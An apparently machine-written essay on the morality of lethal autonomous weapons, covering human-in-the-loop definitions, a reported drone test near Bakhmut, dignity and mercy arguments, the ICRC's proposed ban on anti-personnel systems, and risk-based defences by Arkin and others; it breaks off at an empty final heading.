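# Lethal force without human intervention: is it morally acceptable, and what does it do to soldiers?

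## What it means for a weapon to kill without human intervention

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Most armed drones are not autonomous in this sense, because a pilot watches a video feed, picks the target and fires. Nor is software that recommends targets to an officer. As the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, such software informs a decision to use force, while an autonomous weapon applies the force itself. Navies have had autonomous guns since about 1980, for use against missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. The moral dispute is mainly about autonomous weapons that attack people.

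### One attack, step by step

Suppose a brigade sends a drone over a strip of farmland to destroy enemy trucks. The drone flies a search pattern with its camera running and detects a patch of the image that stands out from the field. It identifies the patch by comparing it with a target profile, a description of the target, such as its shape or heat pattern, that people stored in the software beforehand. A person or the software then decides to attack, and the drone strikes. When the software decides, it may only check whether the match between image and profile passes a set score. If it does, the drone dives.

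Writers on the subject describe a person's role in an attack by its place in a "loop", the series of steps from detecting a target to striking it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack, and nobody can stop it once the weapon is released.

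| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Weapon or person | Weapon | Weapon |
| Detect | Weapon or person | Weapon | Weapon |
| Identify | Weapon may propose, person confirms | Weapon, with a person watching | Weapon |
| Decide | Person | Weapon, unless a person stops it | Weapon |
| Strike | Weapon, after approval | Weapon, unless a person stops it | Weapon |

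People also choose the kind of target, the area and the hour before launching any of these weapons. Sari concludes that even a genuinely autonomous weapon never selects its targets entirely by machine, since it looks for members of a category that a person chose. "Without human intervention" therefore describes the period between activation and explosion. That period can last a few seconds for a gun on a ship, or much longer for a drone that circles until it detects something in the target category. It can also begin unplanned. If jamming cuts the radio link to a drone, its supervisor is no longer on the loop, and the drone is outside human control from then on if its software lets it continue alone.

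### Where real weapons fall

The landmine is the oldest familiar case. It explodes when it detects a weight or a movement, without searching for or identifying a target, perhaps years after the soldier who laid it has gone home. Nobody approves the explosion or can stop it, so the human is as far out of the loop as possible. But selecting, as Sari points out, means choosing between alternatives by some criterion, and a mine doesn't do this because it explodes under whoever steps on it.

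The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy brought into service in 1980 and more than twenty other states have since adopted. It searches for targets, detects them, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input during the engagement. A crew member can watch and stop the firing, which puts the human "on the loop", but an incoming missile leaves little time to intervene.

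A drone that homes in on a target chosen by a person still has a human in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that destroys itself when it hits its target. A pilot flew it, selected the target and gave up control only for the final dive, which the drone could finish even if the link failed. The quadcopters (small drones with four rotors) that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 were somewhat more autonomous. Operators picked groups of targets on a screen, and the software could then correct the flight path after losing the signal and rank the targets it detected.

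The Israeli Harpy drone has also been able to find and attack radar transmitters on its own since the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, has a broader ability to find, select and attack targets without an operator. The evidence in such cases is often poor. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets, which the manufacturer, STM, disputes. Ukrainian investigators make a similar claim about a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

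A weapon's category depends on how it is used, not only on what it can do. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can run an entire mission by itself, and the company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on every target, which puts a human in the loop. The difference is a rule about how the drone is used, and an army can change such a rule much faster than it can build a new aircraft.

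### The official definitions

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous. Weapons meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected are semi-autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) equates that category with a human in the loop.

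One of the directive's examples of a target group is a particular formation of enemy tanks. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at such a formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group an officer approved.

American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase did not appear in the policy before the 2023 revision. The Department of Defense requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) confirms that US policy does not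 prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, has a broader and plainer definition. Autonomous weapons are those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention", as quoted in Ethik und Militär's *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. After a person launches the weapon, information from its surroundings triggers the strike.

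A United Nations group of government experts has debated this question for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report by consensus. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can find a target, choose it and attack it with deadly effect while no human operator intervenes. The chair's June draft did not mention loss of life. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes another late change. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with the weapon, but the final text covers anything "operating together" with it, which could include distant sensors in the same network. Software that only advises on targets is probably still excluded, which is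 how SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, read an earlier draft.

The ship's gun, the Phalanx, shows how far the definitions diverge. It is a supervised autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition and also fits the Red Cross's, since both cover force against any target. A government could argue that paragraph 25 of the UN text excludes the Phalanx because shooting down a missile kills nobody. Another government could reply that the paragraph's scope depends on what a weapon can do, and that the same gun can bring down an aircraft with its crew. A gun that could hit only missiles would fall outside the UN text on either reading but would still be autonomous under the other two definitions.

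### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist published a report by Matthew Sparkes on what may be the first killing by drones that chose their own human targets. Its source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. By Kokhanovskyy's account, the drones then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which software searched a set area and attacked any target it found. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The drones had no data link and sent back no video.

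So nobody watched the attack. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that pilots later flew ordinary drones over the ground and found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers. That the autonomous drones had killed them was inferred from the bodies. The inference is plausible, but shells, mines or piloted drones could also have killed the men on that stretch of front. Nor can anyone calculate a success rate from ten drones and two bodies without knowing what the other drones hit.

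Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls the test a one-off, and Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated it. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Its official position is that it fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and a Ukrainian commander told reporters that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) treats at least two deaths as established fact, but the evidence is too weak for that. It consists of one drone maker's account and an inference from other drones' later observations.

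### Whom a weapon may kill

If the account is true, the dead were enemy soldiers at the front. The law of war allows an enemy to kill soldiers because of their status as soldiers, so an attacker may kill one who is asleep or walking away without showing that he threatened anyone. The best-known moral defence of this rule is in Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which argues that soldiers on both sides have made themselves dangerous to each other and so lose their immunity from attack, whichever side is in the right. Jeff McMahan rejects this in *Killing in War* (2009). He argues that someone who fights only to repel an unjust invasion no more forfeits the right to life than a guard does by resisting a robber.

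The disagreement matters for machines. A sensor might recognise a uniform or a tank, which on Walzer's account largely shows whom one may attack, but no sensor can tell whether a man shares the blame for the war he is fighting in. A human gunner at a distance can hardly tell either, so McMahan's objection also counts against much ordinary warfare.

Two rules limit the permission. Distinction allows an attacker to aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An officer who wants to destroy a mortar beside a block of flats has to decide whether it really is a mortar and whether destroying it is worth the likely deaths next door. Enemy soldiers' deaths do not count as civilian harm. But a soldier who surrenders,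 or whose wounds have put him out of the fight, regains protection, so a weapon aimed at soldiers has to distinguish these people from the rest. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of unlawfully hitting civilians or these protected soldiers. It proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of a person. It would allow other autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a bus that carried troops in the morning may be back in civilian use by the afternoon.

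Lawyers also disagree about when people apply these rules. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. The Red Cross position, as Sari reports it, is that people must finish this before they launch an autonomous weapon. Sari replies that they cannot, because the duty concerns the actual person or object that the weapon will hit, and at launch nobody knows which that will be. The same problem affects proportionality, since nobody can weigh civilian harm against the value of an unverified target. In the test near Bakhmut, if Kokhanovskyy described it correctly, distinction depended almost entirely on the choice of area. Whoever drew the boundary had to be right that only enemy soldiers would be inside it until the last drone exploded, and no one would have been there to accept a surrender.

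### Where the views part

Some hold that a person must decide every killing, because a killing that no person has weighed wrongs the victim, even if the victim was a lawful target. Others hold that a machine may decide if it kills fewer people wrongly than soldiers would. Others would let a weapon attack without approval for each target, provided that people are accountable for the result and keep meaningful human control. People have such control when they understand the weapon well enough, and have enough power over where, when and against what it acts, for its attacks to count as their decisions.

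Evidence can settle parts of this question. One part is how often machines and people attack the wrong target. The argument for letting the machine decide depends on that comparison, but someone who wants a human decision behind every death could accept that machines make fewer mistakes and still hold that view. Another is whether soldiers trust these weapons about as much as the weapons deserve, since a supervisor who accepts whatever the screen proposes provides little supervision. It also matters how fear, anger and pity affect the soldier who kills, because taking that soldier out of the decision removes pity as well as panic. Living with such weapons overhead may also harm soldiers and civilians in ways that a count of wrongful deaths leaves out. Most of the evidence on fear and on being watched comes from drones with human pilots, and it is uncertain how much of it applies to autonomous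 weapons.

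## The view that a person must decide every killing

Some people believe that a person must decide every killing, and that a machine should not choose whom to kill even if it never chooses the wrong person. Most other objections to autonomous weapons concern mistakes, such as a drone's software classifying a farmer's spade as a rifle, and would no longer apply if the weapons stopped making such mistakes.

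Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, sorts the case against these weapons into arguments about what they can do, arguments about what people should let them do, and predictions about consequences, such as politicians starting wars more readily when their own soldiers are safe. The arguments about ability would not apply to a perfect machine. The worry about easier wars would remain, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow points out in *Robots and Respect* that piloted drones raise it too. That leaves the claim that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong in itself. Its defenders have appealed to the victim's dignity, the respect that enemies owe each other, and the reasons on which a killer acts.

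### Two deaths in a trench

Suppose two enemy soldiers die in the same trench. An artillery officer has learned that soldiers are holding the trench and orders fire on its coordinates, and a shell kills one of them. An hour later, a drone's software detects a warm, upright shape there, matches it to a stored profile of an armed soldier and steers the drone into it, killing the other. An officer launched the drone to attack any soldier in that area, but nobody approved or watched this attack. Both soldiers are armed, unhurt and not trying to surrender when they are hit, and both die at once, with no civilian nearby. If the drone maker's account of the test near Bakhmut is true, real soldiers have died much as the second soldier does here.

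Anyone who thinks the man killed by the drone suffered a special wrong has to name something that did not also happen to the man killed by the shell. Nobody knew either man's name or saw his face. The drone's software had more information about its target than the gun crew had about theirs, because it checked that he looked like an armed soldier. The shell would have killed a medic standing in the same place.

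### Dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro published an early version of the dignity argument in 2012. As Sharkey reports it, he starts from the law of war, whose rules, unlike those of chess, require interpretation. Red Cross guidance, for instance, lets an army target a civilian only if his actions directly cause enough military harm and aim to help one side against the other. Asaro argues that justice requires whoever applies such a rule to consider the evidence and other ways to read it before reaching an informed opinion. Because a machine cannot do this, he concludes, people have a duty not to let an unsupervised machine decide to kill, even if all its attacks turned out to be lawful.

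Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who served as the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued more directly from the worth of the victim. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Every human being has a worth that does not depend on being useful, so nobody may treat a person as a mere object.
2. A weapon that picks a person out from sensor data reduces him to "an object that has to be destroyed", and leaves him nobody to whose humanity he could appeal.
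3. Killing him in this way therefore violates his dignity, even if the law of war allows an enemy to kill him.

Heyns thought that the people in whose name the machine kills also lose something, because they give up the chance to make a moral decision. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn (2013) argue that a machine cannot be moral and can only follow its programmers' values. In their view, letting it "decide" to kill a rational being means treating that being as an object, which "is to abandon the concept of human dignity".

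Asaro's demand for judgement is hard to meet even in the case of the shell. The artillery officer judged that enemy soldiers were holding the trench and that killing them was worth the ammunition, but he made no judgement about the particular man who died. If a judgement about the place is enough for Asaro, the officer who launched the drone made one too. If Asaro requires a judgement about each person, he rules out most shelling. The remaining difference is one of degree. The artillery officer's judgement is perhaps a minute old when the shell lands and covers one spot, while the judgement behind the drone may be an hour old and cover a kilometre of trench. That is a good reason to limit how long and how widely such a weapon may search, but not to forbid it.

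Maciej Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, disputes the idea that the process behind a killing matters apart from its results. He argues that a process that reliably produces the answers the law of war requires must respond to the facts the law makes relevant, and so cannot be arbitrary. A lawyer might reply that a court that convicts a guilty defendant without a hearing still violates his right to one. This objection has force for civilians, whose protection depends on someone checking who they are. It is much weaker for enemy soldiers, because the law lets their enemies kill them even in their sleep and gives them no right to a hearing.

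A person killed by a shell has nobody to appeal to either, which is a difficulty for Heyns. Zając also argues that armies attack enemy soldiers as threats, not as objects, and that a threat makes force necessary whatever else is true of the person, whether the force comes from a rifle or a robot. This seems right as a description of combat, but it does not fully answer Heyns, who could reply that a human rifleman can at least see the threat as a person.

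Part of the trouble is that "dignity" can mean the worth every person has simply by being human, a person's right to govern his own life, or a high rank that makes everyone inviolable. Zając accepts only the first meaning here, because anyone who accepts war has already accepted that soldiers lose much of their autonomy and inviolability. He also agrees with the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher that calling an act a violation of dignity often adds nothing to calling it wrong, so he asks anyone making a dignity argument to identify a specific wrong to a specific person. Birnbacher thought that only civilians could have such a complaint against autonomous weapons, because soldiers are "part of the game". Zając rightly rejects this. An enemy who kills a soldier by treachery, or with needless pain, wrongs him even though he was a lawful target. The dispute is over whether an enemy also wrongs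 a soldier by letting a machine select him as a target.

Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend dignity in several senses, but that other weapons and technologies do too. Ozlem Ulgen, whose argument Sharkey sets out, holds that autonomous weapons deny the equality of persons, because their users run no risk while their targets run more, and that some of the missiles involved burn their victims' bodies. Both complaints apply equally to a piloted drone. Undignified old weapons do not excuse a new one, but anyone who objects on these grounds is asking for a different kind of war, which a human decision before each shot would not provide. Sharkey wants autonomous weapons banned, and she advises other supporters of a ban not to rely on dignity alone.

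### Respect between enemies

Sparrow asks what enemies owe each other. He starts from Thomas Nagel's principle, in "War and Massacre" (1972), that anything a person intentionally does to another must be aimed at him "as a subject". Hostile treatment should express an attitude to that person, not just to the situation, and he should be able to recognise this. If the principle is to guide conduct in war rather than simply forbid war, a soldier must be able to kill an enemy while still relating to him as one person to another.

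On this account, the rules of war make such a relation possible. A soldier who asks whether the person he is aiming at might be a civilian acknowledges that person's humanity, because he grants that the person may have a right not to be attacked. When an autonomous weapon selects the target, nobody asks this question. Sparrow writes that "in some fundamental sense there is no one who decides" whether the target lives or dies. The killing therefore looks disrespectful, however accurate the weapon is.

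Sparrow then raises a serious objection to his own argument. A weapon that is not a moral agent is a tool, so the relation that matters is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. She does not know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates. When a soldier lays a mine, there is not yet any fact about who it will kill. If respect is possible with those weapons, it is possible with autonomous ones. If the objection holds, the two deaths in the trench are morally alike.

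Sparrow's partial answer is that the more advocates praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that the weapon merely carries out the officer's intention. He links this to the responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing. But he suspects that his answer requires a richer kind of autonomy than some weapons in development will have. His definition of autonomous weapons is already narrower than the official ones. It covers only weapons so complex that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about whom they will attack and why. He means it to exclude automatic guns like the Phalanx, and the trench drone might be too simple for it as well.

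Sparrow's argument therefore depends on convention. Almost everyone considers mutilating an enemy's corpse a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though the dead man does not suffer. What counts as mutilation varies between societies and periods more than the duty to respect the dead does. Sparrow thinks that killing by machine is similar. Surveys show strong public hostility to it, which he interprets as a shared belief that sending a robot to kill someone treats his life as worth little. So even if the officer and the drone's victim do stand in a relation, it is one of disrespect.

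Sparrow uses the same reasoning against a common defence of these weapons, that a victim suffers no differently when the same missile comes from a robot instead of a helicopter. He replies that if the robot is only the officer's means of killing, then we have to judge the robot as well as the missile.

This is the only argument so far that clearly distinguishes the two deaths. Soldiers and civilians have long accepted shelling as a way to fight, and many of them think killing by machine shows contempt. But the wrong it identifies is something like an insult, and whether an act is insulting depends on what people currently take it to mean. If the public got used to autonomous drones, the same death in the same trench would no longer be disrespectful. Sparrow admits that the case is "much weaker than critics might prefer", although he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty. He also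 expects that, if a ban succeeds, people will say it recognised something that had always been true of these weapons. That is hard to reconcile with an argument that bases the meaning of respect on present opinion.

Zając thinks that conduct is enough to respect an enemy. A machine that complied fully with the law of war would respond to the features that make someone a lawful target, and would stop attacking when he surrendered or fell wounded. Its targets would have the chance to surrender, unlike the vermin to which Sparrow compared them in an early draft. Zając argues that enemies have a right to be treated, but not thought of, in a certain way, so if a machine acts exactly as a responsible combatant would, they receive all the respect they can claim.

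On the trench, that seems to me the better argument.

Whether a gunner despises or pities the men he shells, he does the same thing to them. Zając adds that the victims of an aggression need not form any relationship with the aggressor before they fight back. This argument applies only to the defending side, and the aggressor's army can launch the same drone at men defending their own country.

### Acting for the right reasons

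Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) object to machines killing because machines have no motives. In Zając's account of their argument, a soldier ought to have the right reasons for killing, as well as the right targets. A machine cannot act for reasons, because its programmed rules determine its automated responses. Something is therefore morally amiss whenever a machine kills, even if it kills only lawful targets.

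They support this with an analogy. Suppose a sociopath wants to join the army, and everyone is certain that he will obey every rule of war. Many people would still object to sending him into combat, because he would kill without understanding why killing matters. If that objection is sound, it should also apply to a machine that understands nothing. They also point to the old doctrine that a state needs a right intention to go to war justly, and suggest that individual acts within a war need one too.

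A shell has no reasons either. The reasons behind the first death in the trench were the artillery officer's, and the drone's defenders will say that the reasons behind the other were those of the officer who launched it. The argument can separate the two cases only if the drone's selection of a target is enough like a decision to displace the officer's reasons, but not enough like one to involve reasons of its own. Zając doubts that any machine meets both conditions. A simple rule-following weapon could carry out the intentions of its programmers, which might be good. A more complex one, built to pursue goals such as protecting civilians, would behave as though it had those goals, which he thinks is enough for practical purposes. The second half of this reply is weaker, because the sociopath also behaves as if he had a reason.

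Zając's treatment of the sociopath is more convincing. In real life nobody could be certain that such a man would keep to the rules, and Zając suspects that this doubt produces most of the unease. He also points out that the person sent in the sociopath's place might be an idealist, whose life and character the war would put at risk. Nobody would tell a man who was lawfully defending his country to stop until he felt differently. Ordinary soldiers enlist for pay, adventure, comradeship or family tradition, so a rule that only well-motivated people may kill would disqualify a large part of every army, including armies with a just cause.

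Even if the argument succeeds, it may show only that something is missing in whoever or whatever killed the man in the trench, not that he was wronged. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also claim too little to establish that a person must decide every killing. They treat the lack of right reasons as one consideration among others, which a large enough benefit could outweigh. Someone who accepted their argument could still use the drone if it spared enough civilians.

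### The possibility of mercy

Zając thinks most of these arguments draw their appeal from the simpler idea that a person can show mercy, by which he means deciding to spare a combatant whom one could lawfully kill. Soldiers sometimes do this, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks whenever its software finds a match. Heyns had a similar worry about machines that always meet the legal minimum but can never do better. If they replaced soldiers, he wrote, "we may risk giving up on hope for a better world".

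A rifleman or a drone pilot can show mercy to the man in his sights, but nobody was in a position to spare the autonomous drone's victim during his last minute. The difference between the drone's victim and the shell's victim is smaller. A forward observer with binoculars might have seen a frightened boy and called off the guns, but an officer working from coordinates would not have seen him.

This is the only dignity argument that Zając accepts as both valid and distinct from worries about illegal attacks or wider consequences. He then argues that mercy is less valuable than it seems. People admire it partly because soldiers who spare enemies also tend to treat prisoners and civilians well, but a machine could treat both correctly without ever sparing a fighter. Mercy also creates risks, usually for people other than the one who shows it. Ulysses Grant, for example, spared Confederates fleeing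 Richmond, and his men had to fight them again within the week. An ordinary soldier can seldom estimate that risk and has no authority to impose it on his comrades. Zając concludes that in a just war, acts of mercy by ordinary soldiers probably do more harm than good on average.

He makes an exception for children and for people whom a regime has forced to fight by threatening their families. For them he suggests stricter rules of engagement, soldiers nearby who can switch the weapon out of its autonomous mode, and software that recognises children by their height. He also argues that an army that risks no lives of its own could capture enemies instead of killing them. Some of this looks optimistic, because height is a poor guide in a trench, where grown men crouch, and a drone that explodes on its target cannot take prisoners. He predicts that autonomous weapons would make poorly trained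 conscripts useless and so end the practice of sending them to fight, which is possible but speculative.

His estimate also depends on the war being just. The result is reversed for an army fighting an unjust war, since it had no right to kill any of the enemies it spares. Zając answers that such an army should not be fighting. But unjust armies do fight, and they will have these weapons, so mercy is worth more than he allows. The man in the trench lost a chance of living, which matters, but he may not have lost a right, because mercy is by definition something nobody owed him.

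Zając concludes that the absence of mercy cannot justify a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons, given the civilian lives they might save. This conclusion concerns all such weapons, including those that attack vehicles. A ban only on weapons aimed at people would give up less of that possible benefit.

### A ban on weapons aimed at people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a ban of this narrower kind. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict, but its representative, Gisel, stressed that it was not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026). In a joint call with the UN secretary-general in 2023, the ICRC described the autonomous targeting of humans as "a moral line that we must not cross", and the two repeated their demand for a treaty in August 2026. An ICRC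 expert objected then that anti-personnel weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

The text the ICRC submitted to the UN expert group in August would ban any weapon whose target profile represents a person or that a person's presence triggers. It would make the drone in the trench illegal, but not the shell.

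The Red Cross's reasons, however, are mostly about error. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls anti-personnel autonomous weapons ethically unacceptable but leaves the ethical argument outside its scope. Its legal argument is that a person's status depends on context and can change within seconds. A sensor may mistake a soldier putting down his rifle to surrender for one about to raise it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium treat it as surrender while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a base is a lawful target if he means to help the enemy, but not if he means to sell them for his own profit. And a swarm that cannot recognise surrender might leave no survivors, which could violate the rule against denying quarter. These are strong reasons to distrust the machines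 that armies could build now, but they would be much weaker against a machine that never erred.

The ICRC is also concerned about the use of autonomous weapons outside war. Police forces, criminals or terrorists might acquire them, and human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Even a weapon that never misidentified a soldier could be dangerous if one of these groups used it.

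The proposed ban also differs from the moral view on vehicles, because the ICRC would still allow autonomous weapons to attack tanks and warships, which usually have people inside. If a machine's selection wrongs the man in the trench, it is hard to see why it does not also wrong a tank crew. The ICRC's distinction therefore makes much less sense as a rule that a person must decide every killing than as a way to reduce mistakes. It can reduce mistakes because a tank remains a military object whatever its crew is doing, whereas a man can surrender at any moment.

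The ICRC cites the 1997 landmine treaty as a precedent for protecting people more strictly than objects. The treaty bans mines that a person sets off but leaves anti-vehicle mines legal. States had tried restrictions in 1980 and 1996, but most decided that these were not enough. Blinding lasers are a more encouraging example, because states banned them before any army had fielded them. The ICRC hopes states will do the same with anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and argues that armies currently use autonomous weapons against objects. If the account of the Bakhmut test is accurate, states have little time left to ban anti-personnel versions before armies field them.

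The UN draft that governments discussed in August did not prohibit targeting people. On 20 November, the ICRC (2026) regretted that the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026) called for states to return urgently to a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

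That article is best read as its authors' argument, not an official Red Cross statement, because the blog publishes individual writers' opinions. In August, for example, it published *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), whose author warned that automated force would fall hardest on those least able to build or resist it. The Red Cross states its official position in its position paper and its submission to the UN group, where it asks for the same prohibition.

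## The view that a machine may decide if it kills fewer people wrongly

Some engineers, lawyers and philosophers conclude that an army could let a machine choose its targets if it hit the wrong people less often than soldiers do. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people mainly because it expects them to hit the wrong ones, but the same concern for civilians would be a reason to use a machine that made fewer of these mistakes than soldiers.

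The case for this view is clearest from the position of the person who would die. A soldier on night patrol sees a man in a doorway holding a crutch. He fires because it might be a rifle, and he could be killed while making sure. A machine could wait, because an army can replace a machine. Anyone who would still send the soldier, knowing that he is more likely to shoot, has to explain to the man with the crutch why having a human decide matters more than his life. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban* (2022), write that banning a weapon that obeyed the law better than soldiers do would be to "prefer more death to less death simply because humans are doing the killing".

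### Arkin's conditional claim

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has done the most to spread this argument. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that it is unrealistic to expect soldiers to keep to the laws of war in combat, even after training, and that machines could eventually do better, though they would still make mistakes. An armed robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it has not clearly identified a target. It could have better sensors than people do, such as radar that detects people through walls, and combine information from many sources faster. It would not act from fear or anger, and it need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore whatever contradicts their expectations. Arkin believes this contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He adds that robots working beside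 soldiers could record and report crimes, which might deter some.

Arkin argues in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) that if a robot can obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, using it saves civilians and may even be a moral imperative. He compares this with Human Rights Watch's view that armies fighting in cities ought to use precision-guided bombs.

This view depends on robots killing fewer people wrongly than soldiers do, and Arkin expected success "not soon and not easily". His laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation, and nobody had worked out how a robot could recognise soldiers who were out of the fight. He wanted the robots to work alongside soldiers in narrow situations, in wars between states and not against insurgents. He supported a moratorium on deploying them until they met international standards.

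Sparrow objects that "better than soldiers" is the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three. Sparrow thinks it reasonable to demand perfection, because soldiers could in principle avoid all such killings. He argues that sending a machine that will predictably fall short is defensible only if nothing matters except the number of civilian deaths. But the soldier in his example could have done better, while an officer whose available weapons will all sometimes hit civilians, despite every precaution, has no perfect option. Sparrow is right, though, that Arkin's argument relies on adding up deaths, and many philosophers deny that saving some people is enough to justify endangering others.

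### How much risk to civilians is acceptable

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, try to defend autonomous weapons without adding up deaths. No bridge can survive every flood, so a society decides how reliable its bridges have to be. Simpson and Müller call this required reliability a "tolerance level". For an autonomous weapon, it would include how often the weapon may attack civilians, perhaps once for every hundred combatants. They ask whether morality could allow any figure above zero.

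One objection is that the army would protect its own soldiers by shifting danger onto foreign civilians, who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller test this objection by extending an example from the philosopher James Lenman. In it, twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and a government can choose among four policies.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
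| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it exposes a million people to five times their original risk to protect the rest. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can resemble G, because the attacking army's soldiers face no risk and the civilians on the other side face less than before. H would be fairer, but they think no such option exists in war, because the technology removes the danger for only one side.

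They arrive at two conditions. A civilian's risk of being wrongly killed by a force that includes autonomous weapons must be lower than the risk from an all-human force, and it must also be as low as technology allows. An army may not raise the risk to civilians to protect its soldiers.

Simpson and Müller think some weapons will meet this standard, most obviously in the air, under water and in nearly uninhabited country. They also suggest weapons that patrol a border against tanks, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. Sparrow accepts that machines might prove more reliable than people against tanks, ships and aircraft in a limited area, and the Red Cross's proposed treaty would allow such weapons. The treaty would not allow another of Simpson and Müller's examples, a weapon that targets pickup trucks with machine guns on the back, because a pickup is not military by nature.

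Their argument depends heavily on r1 being a fair starting point. They compare the army to a council that builds a dam above a village that often floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers still gain if a burst is less likely to drown them than the floods were. Unlike the council, which did not cause the floods, the army causes the danger it offers to reduce. Sparrow makes a similar point about civilians who say they would rather face machines than soldiers. Their consent is close to coerced, because the same army threatens them with both. An army repelling an invasion can fairly use r1 as its baseline, since it has to fight and will endanger some civilians whatever it does. An aggressor cannot, because it had no right to impose that risk, although civilians are still better off if it uses the safer weapon.

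### The duty not to risk soldiers needlessly

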